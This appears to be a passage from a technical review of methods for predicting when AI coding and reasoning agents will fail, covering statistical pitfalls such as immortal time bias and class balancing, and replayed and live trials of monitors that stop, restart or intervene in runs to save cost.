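The same mistake can make a harmless action look dangerous. Suppose the agent in the example has a 5% chance of running the test suite at each step, and running it doesn't affect the outcome. A researcher divides the runs by whether the agent ran the tests within the first 20 steps. The chance of this is 40% in a successful run, which has only ten steps, and 64% in a failed run, which has 20. As a result, 52% of the runs with tests fail, compared with 29% of the others.

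Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a Canadian study of 22,620 patients discharged from hospital with chronic lung disease. The study counted 11,481 of them as users of inhaled steroids because they filled a prescription within 90 days of discharge, and it found a 29% lower death rate among users. But no user could have died before filling the prescription, which is why that period is called "immortal". A patient who died on day 20 without filling one counted as a non-user.

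The usual remedy is landmark analysis. Researchers choose a fixed time, keep only the patients still under observation then, and classify them by what has happened so far. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival* applied this method to patients with a rare skin cancer, comparing those whose tumours had shrunk by week 7 with the others still alive at that point. Six months after treatment began, all of the first group and 65.5% of the second were alive. Without the landmark, patients who died in week 3 would have counted as non-responders although they had little time to respond. *Predicting the risk of a clinical event using longitudinal data* uses each clinic visit as a landmark and predicts the remaining course for the patients still at risk. An agent monitor does something similar after each step.

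In the agent example, a landmark at step 5 divides the 100 active runs by whether the agent has run the tests so far. Both groups then have an expected failure rate of 40%, which is correct. However, using a landmark loses data. The cancer study had to leave out six patients at week 7 and 13 at week 13. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* also warns that a suitable landmark is hard to choose and does not carry over from one study to another. For agents, it is safer to report results at several steps, along with the number of runs still active at each.

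Researchers have used matching in both training and tests. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), Wang, Lyu and colleagues train on pairs of successful and failed prefixes from the same task and a similar stage of the run. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether their detection probe reacts to the fatal step of a mathematics attempt. Its predicted chance of success was lower there than at other steps of the same attempt, but fatal steps come late, where predictions may be lower anyway. When they compared only steps at similar positions, the difference remained for the larger model, but they detected none for the smaller one, for which they had about a tenth as many cases.

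### How Dream2Discern selects prefixes

To train Dream2Discern, Zhang and colleagues took from each failed run only the prefixes that end at or after the annotated decisive step. Successful runs have no such step, so they assigned each one a step drawn from those annotated in failed runs and took prefixes ending at or after it. They then kept equal numbers of prefixes from successful and failed runs for every combination of ending step, distance from the decisive or assigned step, and whether the prefix was the complete run. This left 8,454 prefixes from 1,821 of the 1,944 available AFTraj-2K runs, an average of 4.6 per run.

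The matching prevents the estimator from using the step number as a shortcut, at least in the stored set, but it also discards prefixes without a counterpart. In the running example, no success lasts longer than ten steps, so the procedure would discard everything after step 10. Training may then undo part of the balance. For each batch, the program picks a group of related tasks, then a run, then one of that run's stored prefixes, choosing uniformly at each stage. Each prefix therefore gets less weight if its run has many stored prefixes, much like weighting by 1/T.

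Selection by annotated error has a larger effect. Suppose the agent in the example makes a visible error at step 4 in 20 of the failed runs and at step 8 in the other 20. At step 5, 80 runs contain no error yet, and 20 of those (25%) will fail. But Dream2Discern's procedure leaves out those 20 at step 5 because their errors come later. All the error-free prefixes it keeps at that step come from successful runs, so the best prediction of their risk of failure is 0%. After the error, the predicted risk jumps to 100%. The estimator would show a drop in value of 1.00 at the annotated step even where the true drop is 0.75.

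As with first-mistake labels, the score then comes closer to detecting annotated errors than to estimating the chance of failure. The labels used by Pan and colleagues, which mark the early prefixes of failed runs as sound, have much the same effect, because the 80 error-free prefixes again train the estimator to predict a risk of 0%. Estimating the chance of failure would require training data that includes the early prefixes of failed runs, labelled with the outcome. The estimator would then need more runs, because many early prefixes that look alike would have opposite labels.

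The selection affects only training. Zhang and colleagues tested Dream2Discern on all prefixes except complete runs, including the hard early ones before the annotated error.

### Balanced classes and the odds correction

Dream2Discern also fills each batch with equal numbers of successful and failed prefixes, a common practice when one outcome is rare. If 20% of the prefixes come from failed runs, the true odds of failure are 1 to 4. Balancing makes each failed prefix count four times as much as a successful one, so the learned odds are four times too high, and dividing by four corrects them. For example, a balanced score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. The corrected odds are 0.25, which gives a failure risk of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

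*Computational analysis of mRNA expression profiling in the inner ear* uses this correction in the form

p′ = βp / (βp − p + 1),

where p is the balanced score and β is the share of the more common class that the researchers kept. Here β is 0.25. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.69.

*Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* reports that balancing the classes can badly distort predicted risks without making the model much better at ranking cases, and that changing the alarm threshold sometimes brings the same benefit. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) use logistic regression to illustrate this problem in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*.

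The correction leaves the order of scores unchanged, so it does not affect AUROC. It also does not affect Dream2Discern's alarms, because Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds from the scores of successful runs. It matters when a developer compares the score with a cost or with the chance of success after a restart. The formula assumes that balancing is the only distortion and that the failure rate in use is known. It cannot restore the missing early prefixes of failed runs.

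### Test scores that reward length and difficulty

Many tests pool prefixes from all steps. In the running example, an estimator that outputs only the step number would reach a pooled AUROC of 0.83, although its AUROC at any single step is 0.5. The pooled score is higher because two thirds of the prefixes from failures come after step 10 and so outrank every prefix from a success. The other third rank no better than chance.

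Giving each run a single score does not necessarily remove the effect of run length. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use the highest score that a run reaches at any step. Suppose that failed runs have 30 steps, successful runs have 10, and the scores are random. The highest score in a pair of runs would then come from the failed run three times out of four, so an estimator with no predictive ability would have an AUROC of 0.75. With the same random scores, a threshold that raises a false alarm in 10% of the successful runs would raise an alarm in 27% of the failed runs, because they have three times as many steps.

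A live monitor can legitimately use run length as evidence. In the example, a rule that stops every run at step 11 would catch all failures with no false alarms. But a trained estimator is useful only if it does better than such a rule, so tests need a baseline that uses length alone. Wang and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Subhnil and colleagues all included one. This baseline takes almost no effort to add, but it cannot show whether an estimator combines length with other evidence, which a comparison at fixed steps can show.

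The relation between length and failure may also change with the data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção. Failed runs were longer than successful runs by the same agent, but when different agents were compared on the same task, the failed runs were often shorter. An estimator that learns to predict failure from length on one agent's runs may therefore make wrong predictions for another agent.

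Task difficulty can inflate scores too, even if all runs are equally long. A score based only on other attempts at the same task had an AUROC of about 0.95 on the runs of Shen and colleagues' coding agent. In the agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs of a failed and a successful run came from different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only the failure rates reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 over all runs but exactly 0.5 within tasks. Early monitors that read the runs scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks.

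Splitting the data by task prevents an estimator from memorising which training tasks are hard. The split has to come before the runs are cut into prefixes. Otherwise, step 5 of a run can be in the training data and step 6, with the same label, in the test data. Zhang and colleagues kept the existing AFTraj-2K split and found that 19 groups of related tasks occurred on both sides, which affected 26 of the 332 test runs. Splitting by task makes small benchmarks harder to use, because holding out a tenth of TerminalBench's 89 tasks would leave only about nine for testing.

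Even with a clean split, the score can still reflect task difficulty, because an estimator can judge new tasks by their description. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model that predicted success on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks with an AUROC of 0.786 from the problem statement alone. Only comparisons between attempts by the same agent at the same task rule this out, and they require repeated attempts with different outcomes. The LiveClawBench collection in the study has 6,834 runs, but only 21.9% of its agent-task combinations include both successes and failures, and these supply 1,000 pairs.

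### Runs that never enter the data

If the researchers kept only runs of at least 20 steps, so that each could supply the same checkpoints, they would discard every success. At step 5, the estimator would then predict a 100% risk of failure, instead of the 40% it predicts with all 100 runs. A run should enter the data at step t if it has reached step t, whatever happens later. Late checkpoints will then have fewer runs than early ones, so their results will be less certain.

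Restart studies often exclude tasks that the agent almost always or almost never solves, as Shen and colleagues did. This focuses the work on failed runs that might have succeeded and reduces the influence of task difficulty. But an estimator trained on such tasks gets no examples of hopeless ones, so it isn't trained to predict a value near zero at the start. Selection also depends partly on luck. An agent with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 19% chance of succeeding in two to six of eight attempts, which gives a measured rate of at least 25%. Researchers can avoid this error by selecting tasks with one set of attempts and measuring their success rates with another, which doubles the number of attempts.

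Limiting the comparison to tasks with both successes and failures has a similar effect. If the agent's success rate on a task is q, the probability of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, this is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten. The set of tasks in the test therefore depends on how many times the researchers ran each one.

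Restarts also require runs that a computer can replay exactly, and a long run has more steps at which the replay can differ from the original. If 1% of steps fail to replay, 90% of the 10-step runs in the example can be replayed in full, but only 74% of the 30-step runs. The share of failures among the remaining runs then falls from 40% to 35%. Shen and colleagues could not replay 17 failed runs and drew only six replacements from runs of similar length, so this limits the bias only partly. Replacement also does not help if the commands that cannot be replayed are related to failure. Publishing the share of replayable runs by length and outcome would show how serious the problem is.

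Once a monitor is in use, its alarms change the data. Suppose the monitor in the example stops 50 of the 100 runs at step 5, of which 30 would have failed and 20 would have succeeded. Nobody observes how these runs would have ended. If the developer leaves them out, the remaining data show a failure rate of 20%. If the developer counts them as failures, the rate is 60%, and the 20 wrongly stopped runs are recorded as correct alarms. Without the monitor, the rate would have been 40%, so an estimator retrained on either set will be wrong.

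One remedy is to let a random tenth of the flagged runs continue and count each of them ten times. On average, the five runs continued out of 50 would include three failures and two successes, and the estimated failure rate would be correct again. But an estimate from only five runs would be very noisy, and the developer has to spend compute on runs that will probably fail. If the predicted failure is a safety violation, letting flagged runs continue may be unacceptable outside a sandbox. The problem is easier to avoid in an experiment. Liang and colleagues, for example, let all runs finish and calculated the accuracy at each step on the complete set before applying any stops.

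### Noisy values and gaps between checkpoints

Even with a representative set of runs, the measured values are noisy. If each value is estimated from eight continuations, as in Shen and colleagues' screening round, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25 when both true values are 0.5. Over 13 checkpoints where the true value stays at 0.5, the largest apparent drop between consecutive checkpoints will average about 0.4. Choosing the largest measured drop therefore tends to pick one that chance has exaggerated.

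Fresh samples correct the exaggeration if researchers keep them separate from the original ones. Suppose chance produced an apparent drop of 0.40, and researchers then run 24 more continuations from each end of the interval. The new samples alone would show no drop on average. Pooling them with the first eight would give an average drop of (8 × 0.40 + 24 × 0)/32 = 0.10, a quarter of the original error. Shen and colleagues pooled their samples this way. Using only the new samples would make the estimate unbiased and raise the standard error only slightly, from 0.125 to 0.144. For a trained estimator, the equivalent is to choose the step with one model and measure the drop with another, trained on different runs.

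Noise can also shift the estimated point of no return. If the true value at a checkpoint is 0.2, eight continuations all fail 17% of the time. Over five such checkpoints, there is a 60% chance that at least one estimate is zero, so a rule that picks the first zero will often pick a step that is too early. Subhnil and colleagues avoid this by requiring the value to stay low at all later checkpoints, but noise can then make the chosen step too late. If the true value is 0.05 at five later checkpoints, with eight continuations each, the chance of at least one success is 87%. A single success in eight exceeds their threshold of 0.1 and moves the fatal step later. This may partly explain why their fatal steps come so late, although they tested some prefixes with 16 continuations, where a single success stays below the threshold.

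Gaps between checkpoints make the location of a failure even less precise. Subhnil and colleagues tested mostly every second step, so a loss at an untested step appears one step late. With wider gaps, the interval with the largest measured drop may not contain the largest single drop. For example, the value might fall by 0.20 at step 12, by 0.20 at step 17 and by 0.30 at step 25. Checkpoints at every tenth step would then show a drop of 0.40 between steps 10 and 20 and only 0.30 between steps 20 and 30, although the largest single drop is at step 25. A fall and a recovery within the same gap can cancel out.

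When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, losses look larger across the wider intervals. If a run loses 0.01 in value at every step, a five-step interval shows a drop of 0.05 and a ten-step interval a drop of 0.10. Shen and colleagues' first round of checkpoints became sparser after step 50, which would make late losses look larger, although they then narrowed down the location of the largest drops. Equal spacing removes this bias, and testing every step would also remove the gaps. But running eight continuations at each step of a 60-step run would take 480 continuations, compared with 331 for their whole procedure, and the estimate at each step would be as noisy as before. When the number of continuations is limited, it is more accurate to report the interval in which the value fell than to name a single step.

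## Trials in which an estimator stops or restarts a run

The simplest way to act on a low estimate is to stop the run, which doesn't require knowing what went wrong. Stopping a run that would have failed saves the cost of its remaining steps, but stopping one that would have succeeded loses the result after the developer has already paid for the earlier steps. AUROC isn't enough to determine whether stopping runs is worthwhile, because it doesn't account for the cost of the steps and checks or the choice of threshold.

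### The cost of stopping

Liang and colleagues judge their StopLoss monitor by the cost per retained success:

CPS = (cost of the agent's steps + cost of the checks) / number of successes that remain.

Suppose an agent makes ten runs. Six succeed and cost $1 each, and four fail and cost $3 each. A monitor stops three failing runs halfway, saving $4.50, and one successful run halfway, saving $0.50. The table compares this monitor with one that has more expensive checks and another that stops a second successful run.

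| Policy | Agent's steps | Checks | Successes left | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | $18.00 | – | 6 | $3.00 |
| Stops 3 failures and 1 success | $13.00 | $0.50 | 5 | $2.70 |
| Same stops, costlier checks | $13.00 | $3.00 | 5 | $3.20 |
| Stops 3 failures and 2 successes | $12.50 | $0.50 | 4 | $3.25 |

All three monitors catch the same failures, but only one of them saves money. Let g be the share of the agent's cost that the stops save, m the cost of the checks relative to the agent's full cost, and f the share of successes lost. The cost per success changes by the factor (1 − g + m) / (1 − f), so it falls only if

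g > m + f.

In the second row of the table, g is 28%, m is 3% and f is 17%, so the monitor is worth using. In the third row m rises to 17%, and in the last row f rises to 33%.

This rule values each lost success at the average cost of a success, here $3. That is fair if the developer has many interchangeable tasks and wants to solve as many as possible for the money. A developer who needs one particular bug fixed may lose far more than $3 from a lost success.

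Most results on stopping come from *replay*, in which researchers score the prefixes of finished runs and calculate what they would have saved and lost by ending each run at its first alarm. This method is sound for a monitor that can only stop runs, because the monitor doesn't affect a run before stopping it. Measuring how an agent responds to a restart, a warning or an undone action requires new runs.

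### StopLoss on replayed coding runs

StopLoss consists of five separately fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on copied labels. At step 5 and every three steps after that, each copy receives the step count and the agent's last three actions and observations. The program reads each copy's probability that the next word is "abort" rather than "continue" or "deliver", and stops the run if the average over the five copies reaches a threshold.

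As in PrefixGuard, the threshold depends on the highest score each successful run reached. Liang and colleagues took 90 successful runs from held-out repositories in the training collection and placed the threshold just below the fourth-highest of these scores and above the fifth-highest, so that it would have stopped four of the 90 runs. For a second agent, they used 74 of that agent's own successful runs and left the tasks from those runs out of the stopping test.

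The researchers replayed runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 213 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more. They measured ranking by AUROC, comparing only prefixes on which the agent had spent similar amounts, which removes most of the advantage an estimator could get by simply counting steps.

| Benchmark and agent | Ranking score | Change in cost per success | Successes retained | Failures stopped |
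|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.622 | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.561 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.614 | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.579 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

The ranking scores are modest, and they may partly reflect the monitor detecting hard tasks rather than runs that have gone wrong. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends reporting the AUROC among attempts at the same task alongside the pooled AUROC, but here each agent attempted each task only once. The distinction matters little for stopping, because a run on a hopeless task is worth ending either way, but it matters a great deal for restarting, because the new attempt is at the same task.

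The 4.5% saving on Verified comes from few runs. StopLoss stopped nine of the 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, six of them failures. In a larger set of 499 runs, it made eight correct stops, three of which accounted for 66% of the savings. It correctly stopped a SymPy run at step 17, while the agent was still investigating nested sums, saving $0.23 of the run's $0.31 cost. It wrongly stopped a scikit-learn run at step 20, while the agent was repeatedly trying to recover a stuck terminal. That run had a failure score of 0.955 but went on to pass.

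On Pro, StopLoss lost 40 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 144 successes, although the saving looks much better there. The published cost figures imply that it saved about $11 in total, or roughly 27 cents for each success it lost. Anyone who values a fixed bug at more than that would have done better without the monitor. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more expensive agent, StopLoss lost nine successes and saved about $15 to $20 for each.

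The 40 lost successes also show how badly a threshold can transfer. Liang and colleagues aimed to stop at most 5% of the successful runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, but stopped 1.0% on Verified and 27.8% on Pro, although the ranking scores were almost the same. Most of the increase probably comes from successful runs on Pro receiving higher failure scores. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs on Pro allowed more checks and therefore more chances of an alarm, but this can explain only a little of the increase. The median successful run had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, which means four checks instead of three, and a fourth check at the same alarm rate would raise 1.0% to about 1.3%.

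### A better judge that raised the cost

Liang and colleagues also had general-purpose language models score the same three-step excerpts. On Verified, Claude Opus 5 ranked the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 better than StopLoss did (0.747 against 0.561). Opus 5 stopped 32% of the failures and kept 95.7% of the successes, but raised the cost per success by 34.7%.

The cost of the judge's checks explains this result. The stops saved 16.0% of the agent's cost, but the checks added 44.9%, so the break-even rule gives a cost-per-success factor of (1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / 0.957 = 1.347. If the checks had been free, the same stops would have cut the cost per success by about 12%. StopLoss never raised an alarm in this setting, so it didn't help, but it cost almost nothing. Checks were even more expensive relative to the agent when GPT-5.6 Sol judged GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified. They cost $33.20, while running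 the agent to the end on all 425 tasks cost $28.44.

Expensive judges look better when the agent's own steps are expensive. On Pro, Claude Opus 5 as the judge lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's cost per success by 26.5%, close to StopLoss's 30.6%, and lost five successes, while StopLoss lost nine. A developer who cares about solved tasks could reasonably prefer the judge on Pro.

StopLoss's checks cost about $0.0002 each. This estimate assumes GPU time at $0.80 an hour and leaves out training and idle hardware. The saving on Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna would disappear if the checks cost 3.8 times as much, while both savings on Pro would remain even if the checks cost ten times as much.

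### Cheaper signals and graded tasks

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) monitors runs with a set of decision trees instead of a second language model. It is meant for agents that run on a laptop, where a failed coding run used about 3% of a large battery. The trees receive the ten lowest word probabilities from each step, the length of each output, and the overlap between neighbouring steps, which may show that the agent is stuck in a loop. The monitor checks each run once, at a fixed step.

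For an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which solved 18.8% of SWE-bench Verified, the monitor's AUROC was 0.6 to 0.7 in the first ten steps. In replay, a check at step 5 cut wasted energy by 18 to 19% while losing less than 5% of the successes. The measure counts energy spent on wrongly stopped successes as waste but does not otherwise penalize losing them. The loss is also hard to estimate because 5% of the agent's 94 successes is fewer than five runs. Pham and colleagues found that the monitor, using the word probabilities of a much smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, predicted that model's failures on question-answering tasks no better than chance.

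Some long tasks have a score that improves gradually instead of a pass or a fail, so stopping early gives up only part of the result. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict how much a run's score will still grow and weigh that gain against the computation needed to continue. In replay, their stopping policy saved about a third of the running time. It lost 2.4% of the score on one benchmark, where they tested it on individual runs. It lost 3.3% on another, where they had only average curves and could not test decisions about single runs.

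### FailFast compared with run length

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang and colleagues describe a two-part system. FailFast, the part that stops runs, is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that takes as input the issue text, the last eight steps and the most recent step that changed the code. They trained it on 11 Qwen3.6-27B runs for each of 350 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on five runs for each of 100 other tasks.

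Besides the copied label, every training prefix has a progress label. To get it, the researchers re-executed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the benchmark's tests on the unfinished patch. The label q is the share of the originally failing tests that now pass. It starts at 0 and changes only when the agent edits the code. The loss is

L = CE(s, Y) + 0.5 CE(a, q) − 0.25 log σ(s₊ − s₋),

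where CE is the cross-entropy, s is the score for eventual success, a is the predicted share of tests, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The last term compares a prefix of a successful run, with score s₊, to a prefix of a failed run at the same task and a similar stage, with score s₋. A score that reflected only the task's difficulty would be the same for both, so it could not reduce this term.

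On the smaller agent, Qwen3.5-9B, adding the progress labels raised recall from 35.5% to 41.7% at a false-alarm target of 5%, but made little difference at looser targets and slightly lowered recall when the target was 25%.

FailFast raises no alarm before step 20, and only does so after several suspicious steps. Wang and colleagues compared it on replayed runs with a version of AgentStop that checks at every step and with a rule that uses only run length. The table gives the share of all tokens saved at the 5% target. The last column is for monitors trained on the same agent they monitored.

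| Agent | FailFast | AgentStop, adapted | Run length alone | FailFast trained on this agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | – | 12.0% | – |

Run length alone therefore accounts for more than half of FailFast's savings on the main agent and a larger share on the others. These percentages also don't account for the successful runs lost by stopping early. On Qwen3.6-27B, FailFast stopped 67 of the 500 test runs, including 16 that would have passed. Tokens per retained success fell by about 16% with FailFast and by about 7% with the length rule, which also stopped 16 runs that would have passed.

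FailFast catches more failing runs than the length rule mainly because it uses the agent's recent steps. At the 25% target, the length rule caught 51% of the failing runs and the full version of FailFast caught 68%. FailFast caught 56% without the recent steps and 65% without the issue text.

### Moving a monitor to another agent

The first four columns of the table show whether a monitor trained on one agent works on others. FailFast was trained only on Qwen3.6-27B, but it outperformed run length on all four agents, including one that is available only through a company's interface. AgentStop cannot monitor such an agent if the company withholds word probabilities.

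Training a monitor on the agent it watches still helps a good deal. On Gemma4-31B, the agent's own monitor saved 22.8% of the tokens, while the transferred monitor saved 14.6%. The two caught about the same share of failing runs (25.9% and 27.2%), so the transferred monitor must have raised its alarms later or caught runs that would have used fewer tokens.

StopLoss transfers less well. Liang and colleagues trained it on GPT models only. At step 8 on Verified, its AUROC was 0.627 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.578 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They recalibrated the threshold on runs by the Claude agent, but changing the threshold cannot improve how poorly StopLoss ranks those runs.

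The FailFast results also provide little evidence about whether a threshold transfers, because Wang and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on that agent's evaluation runs. The results were nearly the same when they chose the threshold on some of the tasks and tested it on the others, but the agent and the benchmark did not change. StopLoss's 27.8% false-alarm rate on Pro is a better guide to what can happen when a developer applies a threshold to new kinds of task.

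### Restarts with and without the earlier edits

Stopping a run can lower the number of solved tasks but cannot raise it, so Wang and colleagues followed each alarm with a new attempt by the same agent, with a full new budget. The agent does not see the earlier conversation. In the version called RestartSmart, it can inspect and apply the code edits from the stopped run, and a note warns that those edits may be incomplete or wrong. In the control, a plain restart, the agent gets nothing from the stopped run. The alarms come from recorded runs, but the new attempts are live.

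At a false-alarm target of 25% on Qwen3.6-27B, FailFast flagged 194 of the 500 runs. Because the recorded runs had all finished, the researchers knew how each would have ended. The published percentages imply these counts:

| After the alarm | Successes among 80 runs that would have passed | Successes among 114 runs that would have failed | Success rate over all 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 80 | 0 | 66.6% |
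| Plain restart | 58 | 23 | 66.8% |
| Restart with earlier edits | 73 | 33 | 71.8% |

A plain restart gained one success in 500 runs. In terms of the restart rule from Shen and colleagues' coding experiment, a fresh attempt at the flagged tasks was no more likely to succeed than continuing, so the alarms did not identify runs that had gone wrong on otherwise solvable tasks. Task difficulty explains a good part of this. A plain restart uses nothing from the old run, yet it succeeded in 73% of the cases where the old run would have passed and in 20% of the others, a gap that only differences between the tasks can produce. *Continue or Restart?* supports this explanation, since early prefixes there failed to rank attempts at the same task.

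The edits therefore account for the gain from 66.8% to 71.8%. Of the 25 additional successes, 15 were runs that would have passed without intervention but failed after a plain restart, so the edits mainly limited the damage from false alarms. The other ten came from failing runs in which the earlier work was apparently worth keeping.

RestartSmart also lets the old run continue after the alarm until the agent makes its next edit and then goes five steps without another. Some runs may have finished their fix in that time. When the researchers cut the run at the alarm instead, the restarts lost 15 of the 80 successes, up from seven. A plain restart lost 22, so roughly half of RestartSmart's advantage came from work the agent did after the alarm.

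RestartSmart used 43.8% more tokens than a single attempt, and the plain restart used 18.2% more. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. The two kinds of restart use equal numbers of attempts. A further control would offer a new attempt the edits from randomly chosen runs. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the monitor and how much would have come from any second attempt with access to earlier edits.

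The advantage of passing on the edits was statistically clear for Qwen3.6-27B (p = 0.001 at the 25% target). For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B, the advantage was about two points and each result could have been chance, but the combined result for all three agents was clear. These tests treat the 500 runs as independent, but the runs come from only 100 tasks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

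### Accurate warnings that did harm

A developer can also intervene without ending the run. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in live runs. When a critic trained on copied labels predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks.

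On HotPotQA, whose questions require several documents, none of the four versions improved any of the three agents. The best version lowered Qwen-3-8B's success rate by 2.3 percentage points, left GLM-4.7's unchanged and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 64.0% to 38.5%. In ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail, the best versions raised success rates by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

To explain the difference, Vasudev and colleagues write the change in the success rate as

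change = p r − (1 − p) d.

Intervening helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d), where p is the agent's failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that intervening turns into successes, and d is the share of successes it turns into failures. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, below the agent's 89%, so the agent failed often enough for the intervention to help.

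The same formula applies to the restarts of Qwen3.6-27B, which failed in 33.4% of its runs. With a plain restart, r was 13.8% and d was 6.6%, so the break-even failure rate was 32.4% and the restarts barely helped. Offering the edits raised r to 19.8% and lowered d to 2.1%, which reduced the break-even rate to about 10%.

The values of r and d also reflect luck. Suppose every task has a 10% chance of success and the intervention does nothing. A second round of runs would turn 10% of the failures into successes (r) and 90% of the successes into failures (d). The formula correctly gives a net effect of zero, but a developer who looked only at d would think the intervention was ruining good runs. The pilot's rates are consistent with nine lost successes out of 16, and 16 successes are too few for a precise estimate of d.

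Better timing would not have fixed the poor result in the HotPotQA trial. With Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% without intervention, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but came at random steps. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer and abandoned it after the rollback. A perfect critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added 4 to 8 points to the success rate, while choosing perfectly between two finished attempts would have added 7 to 11.

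The critic's AUROC may also partly reflect task difficulty, since the 1,372 test examples come from only 21 tasks.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in live coding runs. They reproduced a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 watches the agent and writes advice. With this advice, the weaker Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, while Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. Both changes are at the edge of what chance could produce.

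### Predicting the effect of an action

A failure score does not specify what to do about the failure. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides at each point what work is worth doing with its remaining computation. The agent did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across four benchmarks and three frontier models, and it often kept improving at budgets where direct control levelled off. It also combined earlier results and judged its own answers better, so the gains do not measure the value of early stopping.

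*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller on the effects of interventions. To get each label, the researchers copy a run at a checkpoint, force one type of action for a single turn, let the original agent continue, and grade the result. The controller learns to predict this result for each available action and proposes the one with the best predicted result. A failure score doesn't compare actions in this way, and a run that is likely to fail may have no action that improves its chances.

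The labels describe runs in which the original agent takes over after one forced turn. If the controller intervenes repeatedly, the run no longer fits that description, and the predictions may be wrong. As a safeguard, the paper has the controller hand the run back to the agent when it proposes the same type of action three times in a row. The controller does not carry out the third action, and the agent finishes the run alone.
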